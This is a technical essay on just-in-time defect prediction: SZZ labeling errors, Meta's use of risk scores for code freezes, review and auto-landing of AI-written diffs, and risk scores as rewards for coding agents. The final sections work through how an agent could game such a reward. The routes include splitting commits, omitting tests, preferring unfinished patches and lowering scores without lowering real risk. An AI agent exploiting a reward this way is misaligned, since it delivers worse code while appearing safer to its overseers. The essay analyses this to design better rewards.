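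Fan and colleagues measured the importance of each metric by shuffling its values among the test commits and counting the additional wrong predictions. The number of files was the most important metric in most projects, regardless of which labels were used. Lower ranks were less stable. With naive Bayes, for example, the number of deleted lines was among the top three metrics in seven projects with RA-SZZ labels but in only two with the original labels. With the random forest, the top three across the projects were always the number of files, the lines added and the file size, but the second and third places still changed within projects. A team that explains a risk score by its second or third most important metric may therefore be describing an effect of labeling errors.

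### The limits of RA-SZZ as a reference

The error rates in this study measure disagreement with RA-SZZ, which itself makes many mistakes. When Rosa and colleagues tested a version of RA-SZZ with a better refactoring detector against developers' statements, its precision was only 35%. The detector Fan and colleagues used recognizes 13 types of refactoring, and an earlier check by Neto and colleagues found that 8.5% of the lines RA-SZZ flagged as faulty involved refactorings it had missed.

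MA-SZZ also has an advantage in this comparison, because RA-SZZ is MA-SZZ with refactoring detection added. MA-SZZ's error rates of 3% and 4% mainly show that two closely related methods agree.

A more serious limit is that all four variants identify bug-fixing commits the same way and apply the same date check. Any error in those steps appears in every training set and in the test set, where it counts as correct. Herbold and colleagues found that about half of the supposed fixes in similar Apache projects did not fix a bug. The comparison therefore leaves out what may be the largest source of wrong labels. It also leaves out defects whose fixes only add lines, since none of the four variants can trace them.

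Labels that do not come from SZZ would make a better reference. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (Petrulio, Ackermann et al., 2022) describes how Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, collected such labels by adding a field to its bug tracker where people could name the set of commits that had caused a bug. Developers, testers and users filled it in for more than 22 months, with some help from automated tools, and the dataset links 5,348 sets of commits. Petrulio and colleagues used it to evaluate SZZ, but it could also supply defect-inducing examples for testing a predictor. The clean examples would be less certain, because a commit that nobody has linked to a bug may still contain an undiscovered defect.

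### Errors in the issue reports

*The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction*, an earlier study by Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), did examine errors in the first step of labeling. It used 3,931 issue reports from two Apache projects, Jackrabbit and Lucene, which Herzig and colleagues had already checked by hand to see whether each one described a defect. Of the reports filed as defects, 24% in Jackrabbit and 29% in Lucene did not describe one. Only 1% to 2% of the other reports did.

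To test whether these errors were random, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues first trained a model to predict which reports had the wrong category. Its F1 was 4 to 34 times better than guessing, and its most useful input was how often the same person had misfiled reports before. The chance of a wrong label therefore varies systematically, as in the refactoring example.

They then trained some random forests on the corrected categories and others on the original ones to predict which files would have defects, and tested them all on corrected data. The predictors trained on the original categories had about the same precision but much lower recall. The typical one reached only 68% of the recall of its corrected counterpart in Jackrabbit and 56% in Lucene.

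This loss is much larger than those Fan and colleagues measured. One reason may be that recall depends on a cut-off, so it can fall even if the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. Another may be that the test labels had been corrected by hand, which exposed errors that Fan and colleagues' test set would have shared. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also worked with whole files, which count as defective if even one real defect remains after the correction, so their figures may not apply to commits.

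A third set of predictors was trained on data with the same number of errors placed at random and did worse still, with recall 10% to 16% below that of the predictors trained on the real errors. Systematic errors can reverse the order of two kinds of commit, but in these two projects they did less damage overall than random ones. Experiments that add random errors to clean data may therefore exaggerate the effect of real errors. According to Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment and found that predictors became considerably less accurate when 20% to 35% of the labels were wrong.

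### Correcting the labels of refactorings

Refactorings are often wrongly labeled as bug-inducing, and one remedy is to correct those labels. Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, found refactoring in 41.3% of the commits they examined. They argue that RA-SZZ and the tools it relies on handle refactoring badly in two situations.

The first is a knock-on change. When a developer renames a method, every line that calls it has to change too. The tools detect the renaming but not the edits to the calling lines. If someone later fixes a defect in one of those lines, SZZ wrongly traces the defect to the renaming commit.

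A single line can contain both a refactoring and another edit. In the Ivy project, a developer renamed a variable from `iter` to `iterator` and, in the same line, changed its value to an incorrect one. A method that skips every refactored line would skip this one and label the commit that introduced the defect as clean.

Niu and colleagues therefore sort changed lines into finer categories: plain additions and deletions, moves, refactorings, knock-on changes and other edits. A line can belong to more than one category, and it counts as safe only if it contains nothing but moves, refactorings and their knock-on changes. They used this method to correct the labels of 355 commits in JIT-Defects4J, a widely used dataset, and compared six predictors on the original and corrected versions.

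Four of the six models, including DeepJIT and LApredict, showed no significant difference between the original and corrected data. JITLine and JIT-Fine, which combine change metrics with the text of the code, did better on the corrected data. For models that use code text, Niu and colleagues report F1 losses of 18.6% and 37.3% when the labels do not account for refactoring. Some of this difference could arise because corrected test labels are easier to predict.

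LApredict's result is unsurprising because it ranks commits by added lines, whether or not the labels are corrected. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish harmless large commits from risky ones. Niu and colleagues give the example of a commit to the Commons Math library that added 63 lines, all annotations on existing methods. LApredict ranks this commit as high as one that adds 63 lines of new logic.

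The correction assumes that a refactoring is harmless if the developer carries it out correctly, but developers sometimes make mistakes. Fan and colleagues cite a study by Soares and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of refactoring attempts introduced bugs, but also one by Bavota and colleagues that found refactorings of class hierarchies particularly prone to faults. A rule that treats every pure move as safe would also label the Config.java commit from the earlier example as clean, even though it broke the build. For refactorings, the correction reduces a but somewhat increases b.

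### Removing suspicious labels

Confident learning looks for wrong labels without using rules about refactoring. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for every part gives a probability for each recorded label. The method then removes the commits whose labels have the lowest probabilities and trains a new model on the rest.

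*Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to improve the tracing step. Its system, BIC-Hunter, learns to rank the lines that a fix deleted by how likely each is to be the root cause of the bug. It filters its training examples with confident learning, then trains a neural network on graphs that connect related pieces of code. The top-ranked line was correct in 82.7% of cases, an improvement of 1.7% to 6.2% over earlier methods. Part of the gain may come from the network rather than the filter. The figures also measure only the tracing, not how much a predictor trained on the resulting labels would improve.

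Confident learning works best when wrong labels are exceptions to a pattern that the correct ones establish. If the errors form a pattern of their own, it can remove the wrong examples. In the case of the refactorings and logic changes, the model would assign these probabilities to the recorded labels:

| Recorded label | Number of commits | Probability of the label | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
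| Logic change, defect-inducing | 140 | 0.14 | 100 |
| Refactoring, defect-inducing | 350 | 0.35 | 80 |
| Refactoring, clean | 650 | 0.65 | 630 |
| Logic change, clean | 860 | 0.86 | 760 |

The filter would first remove the 140 logic changes labeled defect-inducing, although 100 of those labels are correct. A predictor trained on the remaining data would assign no risk to logic changes. The 270 refactorings wrongly labeled defect-inducing would stay in the data because the model assigns their labels a higher probability.

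### Which labels make the best training data

More accurate labels usually take more work to produce, so a team may have to choose between a small, clean dataset and a large one with more errors. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* examines this choice for security vulnerabilities, using about 140,000 commits from the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It combines four ways of finding the commits that fix vulnerabilities with four ways of tracing those fixes back to the commits that introduced the vulnerabilities, which produced 28 datasets. The study trained six types of predictor on these datasets and tested them all on the same curated set, so that no labeling method was judged against its own labels.

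In OpenSSL, three methods for finding vulnerability fixes returned very different sets of commits. A method designed for high precision and one based on a language model searched the same information but had only 16 commits in common. Another 113 appeared only in the first method's results and 145 only in the second's. The third method, which searches commit messages for typical phrases, returned 1,086 commits, including 951 that neither of the others found.

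The best labels depended on the task. For classifying commits and ranking them by risk, the best training data came from manually identified fixes and V-SZZ, a vulnerability-specific variant of SZZ that keeps tracing a line back through its earlier versions. This combination was significantly better than 11 of the 15 alternatives. For locating the vulnerable lines within a commit, the best training data came from the high-precision method for finding fixes and tracing by a language model. That combination was significantly better than seven alternatives.

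Manual labeling was not always worth the effort. For classification and ranking, fixes found by the automated high-precision method worked about as well as manually identified ones. For ranking, ordinary SZZ was competitive with manual tracing. This agrees with the formula for constant errors, since a ranking can stay accurate even when wrong labels make the scores unusable as probabilities. The study attributes the results to a balance between accuracy and coverage, because a dataset with few errors can still omit many kinds of vulnerability. Results from two large projects written mainly in C may not hold elsewhere, and vulnerabilities are only a small part of all defects.

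### When the test labels contain the same errors

Most defect prediction studies do not have a curated test set. They label all their commits with one method, then train on some and test on the rest, which can make a predictor look worse or better than it is.

It looks worse if the errors in the test set are unrelated to the score. Let α be the share of defect-inducing labels that are wrong and β the share of clean labels that are wrong. Then

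measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With an α of 0.35 and a β of 0.05, a predictor with a true AUC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.68.

A predictor looks more accurate than it is when the test labels repeat the systematic errors it learned. Suppose the predictor from the refactoring example scores another 1,000 refactorings and 1,000 logic changes, and the same method labels them. The predictor gives each refactoring a score of 0.35 and each logic change 0.14, and the method labels 35% of the refactorings and 14% of the logic changes as defect-inducing. The predictor's calibration appears perfect, and its AUC is 0.64. Measured against the true labels, its AUC is 0.40, which is worse than random guessing. A rival predictor that correctly ranked logic changes above refactorings would have a measured AUC of only 0.36, so a team comparing the two would choose the wrong one.

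A small lead on a benchmark labeled by SZZ may therefore mean only that a predictor reproduces SZZ's errors more closely. This could also explain part of LApredict's success. A large commit leaves more lines for later fixes to touch, so SZZ is more likely to blame it whether or not it caused a defect. Fan and colleagues found that the commits the original SZZ wrongly blames are larger than those it wrongly clears, which is consistent with this explanation. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) conclude that inaccurate labels severely threaten the validity of the state of the art in defect prediction.

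Song and colleagues found that wrong test labels changed measured performance by less than 3%, but this result covers only labels that were wrong because nobody had found the defect by the end of the waiting time. It does not cover clean commits that SZZ mislabels as defect-inducing.

A team can look for such errors by manually checking a random sample of each kind of commit. In the invented example, 100 refactorings would contain about 10 defect-inducing commits, and 100 logic changes would contain about 20. That is enough to show that 0.35 is far too high for refactorings, but the team would need to check a few hundred more commits to be confident which kind is riskier. Fan and colleagues note that manual checks take a lot of work and require detailed knowledge of the project, so they used RA-SZZ as their reference instead.

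## What happened when companies acted on risk scores

Meta avoids many of the errors of SZZ because experts identify the diff behind each serious incident. It has also used risk scores to decide which diffs may land, when, and who must review them. Using the scores this way makes them harder to check, because when Meta holds back a diff because of its score, nobody finds out whether that diff would have caused an incident.

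### Letting low-risk changes land during a freeze

A code freeze is a period when developers may not merge ordinary changes. Meta uses freezes when an outage would do the most harm, such as during major events, or when few engineers are available to repair one. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta moved from blocking all ordinary changes to blocking only some. Engineers had complained that a full freeze also stopped harmless work, such as changes to internal tools. Meta then asked experts to list the parts of the code where changes were most likely to cause incidents, and restricted only changes to those parts.

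Mockus and colleagues used past diffs to compare the experts' list with two logistic regressions. The first estimated the risk of each file, and any diff that touched a risky file would be held back. The second estimated the risk of the whole diff. The experts' list would have held back 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of incidents. With the same share of diffs held back, the file model would have caught 56% and the diff model 60.8%. The diff model was better only when more than about 20% of diffs were held back. Below that level, the file model, which relied on which files had caused trouble before, did at least as well.

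The file model had its first major test over three days in July 2023. It let 74% of diffs land without interruption. Diff authors landed another 8.8% by giving an accepted reason, and about 17% had to wait until the three days were over. Meta had record traffic and no incidents during the test, but the test was short, and the study does not report how many incidents usually occur in three days.

The diff model took over for the winter freeze, which ran at intervals from mid-November into January. It held back 16% of diffs, and authors landed about a third of these after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, landed diffs rose 42% and incidents fell 52%, so incidents per landed diff fell by about two-thirds.

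Mockus and colleagues credit the risk model, but comparing two winters cannot separate its effect from anything else that changed between them. The count would also exclude any incidents that the delayed diffs caused after the freeze. Still, Meta was able to land much more code during a freeze without a visible rise in incidents. Meta reports a similar experience from a 2024 partner event, when more than 10,000 changes landed "with minimal production impact", but it gives no incident count.

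A developer whose diff is blocked can wait, ask for an exception or revise the diff until its score falls. According to Abreu and colleagues, Meta's review tool lists the reasons for a high score and actions that could lower it. Showing this information made some accurate models unusable. In the diff model, more reviewers and higher test coverage correlated with higher risk, probably because engineers add reviewers and tests where they already expect trouble. An author could therefore have lowered the score by asking fewer people to review the code.

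Mockus and colleagues decided they could not deploy a model that could be read as advice to cut reviews or testing. Many of the candidate inputs were closely correlated, so the team could choose a different set that predicted incidents about as well and implied sensible advice. Two models can therefore be equally accurate on past diffs but reward very different behavior once people try to lower their risk scores.

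### Prime Video's test on past changes

Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, blocks all deployments during live events such as football games. Kurup and colleagues want to replace these freezes with a system that flags risky changes for an engineer to check. So far they have tested it only on past commits.

Kurup and colleagues began with 377 reports that engineers had written after incidents caused by code changes. A language model extracted the commits named in the reports, and experts checked the links for 2024. The final dataset has 149 risky commits and 2,831 safe ones. The predictor's 28 inputs describe only the change and the code it touches, including size, complexity, purpose and violations of coding style. The researchers left out the author's history for privacy reasons, and the project's history because new projects have none.

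The best model, which used gradient boosting, caught 78.8% of the risky commits with a precision of 92.6%. It flagged about 127 commits, of which 117 were risky, and missed 32 risky ones. A team using it could have released about 96% of changes during an event. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six examples and asked it to classify the commits directly. It caught nearly as many risky commits, but only 15.7% of the commits it flagged were risky.

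Counting lines worked less well here than in the comparisons where LApredict performed best. The F1 was 0.565 with only measures of how much a commit changed, compared with 0.809 with measures of the code's structure and complexity.

The overall results look much better than Meta's, where the best model caught 26% of incidents by flagging 5% of diffs. Part of the difference may come from the test. Kurup and colleagues split the commits at random, which tends to inflate results, and they kept only risky commits with a clear link to an incident. Logistic regression had a precision of only 11.6% on the same task, which is odd because replacing it with a random forest helped much less in the Apache projects studied by Hesamolhokama and colleagues. The decision trees may have learned some peculiarity of the dataset Kurup and colleagues used.

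A live test would show whether the results hold. Kurup and colleagues plan to start in "shadow mode", where the system scores new changes without affecting their release. Flagged changes would go ahead as usual, so their outcomes would not be missing. A later experiment would test the effects of using the scores.

### Landing AI-written changes without review

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) goes further than a freeze, because it can land a diff that no person has reviewed. Adams and colleagues explain that reviewers could no longer keep up. In one year, diffs per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the average diff landed by a human doubled in size.

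Many of the AI-written diffs come from RACER, a Meta agent that does routine work such as removing unused code. It follows prepared prompts called "runbooks". For one of its diffs to land without human review, it has to pass five stages:

1. The runbook must have a good record. Over the past 60 days, its diffs must have caused no incidents, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit.
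2. The diff must not touch restricted code, such as open-source projects or code covered by financial reporting rules.
3. The risk score must be among the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if Meta has approved the runbook for the looser limit.
4. A language model reads the changes and looks for problems such as logic errors and security flaws. It must classify every change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
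5. The diff must pass automatic validation checks that follow fixed rules.

A diff that fails goes to a human reviewer. One that passes lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Once Meta has approved a program that makes the same mechanical edit throughout the code, that program's diffs skip both the risk score and the language model. Diffs written by people must meet a stricter score limit. Those that pass can land before anyone reviews them, and some need no review at all.

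By the time of the study, published in May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. The reviewed diffs had a third the revert rate and a fiftieth the incident rate of other diffs.

### How much of the difference is selection

Meta's earlier data suggest how much of the gap in incident rates comes from RADAR's choice of low-risk diffs. In the tests by Abreu and colleagues, the best model placed 88.5% of the incident-causing diffs in the riskier half and 11.5% in the safer half. A diff in the safer half was therefore about one eighth as likely to cause an incident, with no change in how people reviewed either half. RADAR's other filters could account for much of the remaining gap. Removing unused code rarely causes an outage, whoever reviews it, and a runbook loses its eligibility if its diffs cause an incident.

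The filters also act together, so the incident rate does not show how much the risk score contributes. The language model might reject nearly every dangerous diff on its own, leaving the score little to add, or the score might filter out most of them before the language model reviews them. Adams and colleagues could learn something about the score's contribution from the mechanical edits that skip it, and from one organization whose limit is so loose that the score hardly filters its AI-written diffs, but they report only combined figures.

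The denominator also matters, because the rates are per reviewed diff and RADAR did not land 38% of those. If none of that 38% landed another way, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high, or about 1/2 and 1/31 of the rates for other diffs.

At one point Meta relaxed the score limit from the lowest 25% of diffs to the lowest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the process less safe, but they cite only overall revert and incident rates, not separate rates for before and after the change.

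Experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This judgment is reassuring, but it is hard to say afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

A randomized experiment could answer the question better. Meta could send a random half of the diffs that pass every stage to human reviewers, which would measure the effect of removing human review. To measure the score's contribution, it could waive the score limit for a random sample of diffs that pass all the other stages. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs at random and that their figures are not causal estimates.

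### A randomized trial of an extra reviewer

Meta ran a randomized trial on the riskiest 5% of diffs. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (2026), Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested a process called Risky Diff Reviewer over five weeks. They assigned 7,813 diffs to the new process and 7,981 to the usual review.

In the new process, the system added a recommended reviewer to each diff. It warned an author who tried to land a diff that still had a high risk score and no approval from a recommended reviewer. The author could then get the approval, revise the diff until its score fell below the limit, add a way to switch the new code off quickly, or dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

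| Outcome | Change relative to usual review |
|---|---|
| Diffs abandoned | +13.09% |
| Diffs with a final score below the limit | +9.56% |
| Versions per diff | +4.89% |
| Reviewer comments | +6.18% |
| Long comments | +9% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.45% |

These are relative changes. If 30% of diffs ended below the limit under the usual review, for example, the new process would raise that share to about 33%. The study does not give the actual shares.

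Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the comparison of two winters. High scores tend to fall somewhat when an author revises a diff, but that happens in both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them. But the same people could work on diffs in both groups and may have carried habits from one to the other.

Abandonment could explain part of the improvement in scores. If authors abandoned their riskiest diffs, a larger share of the diffs that landed would have low scores even if nobody had made any diff safer. But this could explain the whole 9.56% only if authors abandoned at least 40% of diffs under the usual review.

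### Safer changes or only lower scores

Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure whether the new process prevented incidents. They point out that the final risk score is "a model output rather than an observed ground-truth risk outcome", so the result has two possible interpretations.

Authors may have made their diffs safer. They received more comments, from slightly more experienced reviewers, and published more versions. In the invoice project, an extra reviewer might have asked what happens on the 31st, and the author would have corrected the line before it reached a customer. Authors may also have recognized mistakes in some of the abandoned diffs during the discussion.

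Alternatively, authors may have lowered the score without reducing the risk, because a low enough score let them skip the extra approval. They could have rewritten the diff's title or test plan, which the model also takes as input, or abandoned a large diff and submitted the same work as several small ones, each with a lower score. Smaller diffs are easier to review, but together they could still contain the same defect.

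Chance may also have helped. Each version gets a new score, and an author can stop revising as soon as a score falls below the limit. The more versions an author tries, the more likely the model is to underestimate the risk of at least one. Meta wants AI agents to generate risk-reducing changes in the future, and an agent could try far more versions than a person would.

A later trial by the same team compared the original reviewer recommendations with improved ones on 5,372 diffs over two weeks. The better-matched reviewers commented 9.94% more often and accepted 7.77% more diffs, but the share of diffs with a low final score did not change significantly. If expert attention lowered the scores in the first trial, more of it might be expected to lower them further, so this result is weak evidence against that explanation. However, the second trial was shorter and smaller, so it could have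 missed a modest effect.

Some checks would need only data Meta already has. Researchers could score the final code again with the original title and test plan. If the score went back up, the new wording had lowered it. They could also ask experts to compare the first and last versions of a diff without telling them the scores or which process the diff went through.

The decisive measurement is the number of incidents in each group, counting those from every diff that entered the trial and from any new diffs that replaced abandoned ones. If the new process made changes safer, its group should have fewer incidents. Researchers should also compare diffs with similar final scores. If 0.4% of diffs that end below the limit cause incidents under the usual review, but 0.8% do under the new process, the same low score would mean twice the risk under the new process. That would suggest that authors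 had learned to lower the score without making the code equally safe.

Incidents are rare, so such a trial would have to be large. In Abreu and colleagues' data, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of diffs caused an incident. At that rate, each group in the five-week trial would have had about 70 incidents, and a 10% reduction would be only seven, which could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, Meta would need about 170,000 diffs in each group, or roughly two years at the trial's pace. A 30% reduction would take about 11 weeks to detect. A trial that measured reverts or ordinary defects could be shorter because they are more common than incidents, but their labels are less reliable.

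## Turning the risk score into a reward for a coding agent

In Meta's trial, authors could revise a diff until its risk score fell below a limit. Using the score as a reward would train a coding agent to do the same routinely. No published work appears to have trained an agent this way with a JIT defect predictor. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning for software tasks. The rewards in its overview come from test results, test coverage, similarity to a reference solution, search rankings and learned judgments of quality, but not from predicted defect risk. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) borrows ideas from JIT prediction, but only to help an agent find the source of a reported bug.

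Test results alone can miss defects that are discovered later, which is a good reason to add another signal to the reward. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes that had introduced a defect, each with the change that fixed it, typically about three months later. They gave eleven language models the original tasks and ran the tests from the fixes on the results. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but completed the task without the defect in only 14.8%. A reward based on the original tests would treat all the completed tasks as full successes, although about three-quarters of them failed the later tests. When the researchers described the defect in advance, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time, so their main difficulty was noticing the problem.

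### The reward formula

The simplest design subtracts the risk score from a measure of task success:

reward = T − λ × s(X)

T is 1 if the code passes all the task's tests and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of tests passed. If the risk score is calibrated, its weight λ is the harm of a defect relative to the value of a completed task. With a λ of 3, the harm of a defect is three times the value of a completed task, so a 10% risk lowers the reward by 0.3. If labeling errors have pushed the scores closer together, the same λ penalizes differences in risk too little.

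A team can use this formula without training the agent. In best-of-n selection, the agent writes several candidates for the same task, and the team keeps the one with the highest reward.

Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to change the policy. One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with a group of other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

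Training makes attempts with positive advantages more probable. Suppose four attempts pass all the tests and have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, regardless of the weight λ, which cancels out when T is the same for the whole group. Scores of 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 would give the same advantages, so training would respond to tiny, probably meaningless differences as strongly as to large ones. A team can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation.

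The team also has to decide what to score when a task takes several commits. In the invented line-counting model from earlier, a 400-line commit scores 0.27 and a 100-line commit scores 0.076. If the reward used the average score, the agent could cut its penalty by almost three-quarters by splitting the 400-line commit into four equal ones. Adding the four scores instead gives 0.30, so splitting would slightly increase the penalty. The team could also combine all the commits into one patch and score that, but the predictor's training data may include few commits that large.

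### A finished patch against an unfinished one

Suppose the task is to make the invoice program skip public holidays when it calculates due dates. Patch A handles every holiday and passes all ten of the task's tests. It adds 400 lines, 250 of them new tests. Patch B handles only holidays with a fixed date, so it leaves out Easter. It adds 40 lines and passes six of the ten tests. The invented model scores A at 0.27 and B at 0.057.

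If T is the share of tests passed, the rewards are:

| Weight λ | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

The unfinished patch, B, gets the higher reward at any weight above 1.9. Such a weight is plausible, since a billing error can easily cost more than twice what a new feature is worth. But A's high risk score comes mostly from its tests. Without them, A would add 150 lines and have a score of 0.095, so the agent would get a higher reward by leaving them out, whatever the weight. If the model counted only lines outside test files, B would get the higher reward only at weights above about 10.

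Another remedy is to give no credit for passing only some of the tests. B's T is then 0, and A gets the higher reward at any weight up to 4.7. When the weight λ is 1 or less, a patch that passes all the tests never gets a lower reward than one that fails any, because its reward is at least 1 − λ and the other's is at most 0.

A problem remains when every attempt at a task fails. The attempts then differ only in their risk scores, so training favors the one that changes the least code. The team can prevent this by applying the risk penalty only to attempts that pass. Masud and colleagues' Posterior-GRPO does the same with another secondary goal, rewarding good reasoning only when the resulting code works. But the agent then learns nothing from a task until at least one attempt passes.

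### Which inputs the agent controls

An agent can lower its score only through inputs that it can influence. For the change metrics and the commit message, these are:

| Input | What determines it during training |
|---|---|
| Lines added and deleted | The agent |
| Number and spread of files and directories | The agent, within the limits of the task |
| Commit message, including any mention of a fix | The agent, unless the team supplies the message |
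| Size, age and earlier authors of the files | The project's history, once the agent has chosen the files |
| Author's experience | The account that submits the commit |

In their summary of earlier research, Kurup and colleagues say that size and complexity are the strongest predictors and that the developer's experience adds some information. The agent can therefore directly change the strongest predictors. LApredict is the extreme case because it only counts added lines.

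The history of the files is harder for the agent to change. If the faulty code is in a file with many past defects, every sensible attempt has to edit that file and so has the same history. The agent still has some control, for example by putting new code in a new file instead of extending an old one.

Author experience loses its meaning when the author is a coding agent. For a person, the number of earlier commits roughly measures how well they know the project. An agent's thousandth commit may involve no more knowledge of the project than its first, and the model behind the account can be replaced overnight.

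A coding agent often commits under its user's account. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code, but could identify only 3.3% of them from its bot account. They recognized the rest from notes in the commit messages. A predictor that looks up the author's record would therefore often credit the agent with its user's experience.

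The experience metrics can change which patch the agent learns to prefer, even though all attempts at a training task use the same account. Because the logistic function is curved, shifting its input by the same amount for two patches can change the gap between their scores. Suppose an experienced developer's account lowers z, the sum before conversion to a probability, by 1. Patch A's score falls from 0.27 to 0.12 and patch B's from 0.057 to 0.022, so the weight at which B overtakes A rises from 1.9 to 4.1. With a weight of 3, the agent would learn to prefer B, the unfinished patch, under a new account and A, the finished one, under the experienced developer's account. A team should therefore retrain the predictor without the experience metrics, or at least set them to the same value for every task.

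### From human to agent commits

Most existing predictors were trained on human-written commits, but agents now write a growing share. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* links coding agents to the growth in GitHub commits, from one billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by early April 2026, or about 14 billion a year at that rate.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests (proposals to merge one or more commits) from agents with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. Claude Code's pull requests tended to change more files and lines than human ones, while GitHub Copilot's tended to change fewer. The differences were negligible across all agents combined. A predictor that relies on size would therefore receive different input from different agents, and a single correction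 for "agent commits" might not suit any of them.

The researchers also used SZZ to find pull requests that had introduced a bug. Agents introduced bugs about as often as people or slightly less often, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of four periods. The comparison has the usual weaknesses of SZZ, and the researchers identified bug fixes by keywords alone. Data collection ended in November 2025, and most of the agents had appeared that year, so many defects had probably not yet surfaced. This may also partly explain why the agents' bug rate was lower in the later periods.

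Equal overall defect rates would not show that a risk score works equally well for both groups. Suppose half of each group's commits have a low score and half a high one, with these invented defect rates:

| Score | Human commits | Agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% |
| High | 30% | 20% |
| All commits | 20% | 20% |

The score separates risky human commits from safe ones, but it reveals nothing about the agent's commits.

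No published study appears to have tested a JIT defect predictor on agent commits. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) comes closest. Its model scores 33,707 agent pull requests when they are created to predict which ones will take a lot of work to review, and reaches an AUC of 0.96. The model relies on simple features such as patch size and file type. Large patches naturally take longer to review, so the result doesn't show that the same features would predict defects. Meta has published incident rates for AI-written diffs, but they do not isolate the effect of its risk score.

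### When a lower score means fewer defects

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial measures an early sign of a drug's effect, called a surrogate, instead of waiting for the outcome that matters to patients. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for surrogates. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains it, knowing who received the treatment must add no information about the outcome once researchers account for the surrogate and the facts known before treatment.

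For a coding agent, the treatment is a change of policy, the surrogate is the risk score and the outcome is a defect. The condition becomes

P(Y = 1 | s, policy) = P(Y = 1 | s)

Commits with the same risk score, such as 0.2, must introduce defects at the same rate whether they were written by a person, today's agent or the agent after another thousand training updates. If this holds and the score is calibrated, the agent's defect rate equals its average score. Lowering that average from 0.20 to 0.15 would then mean five fewer defect-inducing commits in every hundred.

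Without calibration, a policy with a lower average risk score can have a higher defect rate, even if the score ranks commits correctly. Suppose the real defect rates are 1% at a score of 0.1, 5% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.6. A policy that produces only commits with a score of 0.3 has a defect rate of 5%. A policy that produces 70% of its commits at 0.1 and 30% at 0.6 has an average score of only 0.25, but its defect rate is 12.7%.

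A JIT risk score predicts a late outcome from early information. Athey and colleagues developed a related method, the surrogate index, which uses historical data to predict a long-term outcome from several short-term measurements. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes its use in industry. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), for example, the surrogates for customer retention include how much content people consume after receiving a discount.

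The surrogate index depends on two assumptions, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both as requirements that the relationship between early and late outcomes stay the same. Surrogacy requires it to be the same for treated and untreated people in an experiment, and comparability requires it to be the same in the historical data and the new experiment. A predictor trained on human commits violates comparability if its scores mean something different for agent commits. Retraining on agent commits could correct this, but surrogacy can fail again with every update, since each one changes the agent's policy.

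*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways surrogacy can fail, one of which is that the treatment affects the outcome by a route the surrogate does not capture. If an update made the agent more likely to write `start_day=min(issue_day,30)` instead of the correct line, defects would increase, but a score based on change metrics would stay the same.

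The other is confounding, where something unobserved, such as the difficulty of a task, affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose half of a team's tasks are easy and half are hard. People solve the easy ones in 50 lines and introduce a defect 5% of the time. The hard ones take 400 lines, and 30% of those commits introduce a defect, mainly because the problem is hard. A predictor that only counts lines would learn scores of 0.05 and 0.30. These would be perfectly calibrated on past commits, and on new ones as long as people kept working in the same way.

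Now suppose training teaches an agent to solve the hard tasks in 50 lines by leaving out checks for unusual inputs. The average risk score falls from 0.175 to 0.05. But if the missing checks raise the defect rate on hard tasks from 30% to 40%, the overall defect rate rises from 17.5% to 22.5%. Researchers call it a "surrogate paradox" when the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse. The score's accuracy on historical data cannot rule this out, because those data contain no hard tasks that someone solved in 50 lines to get a better score.

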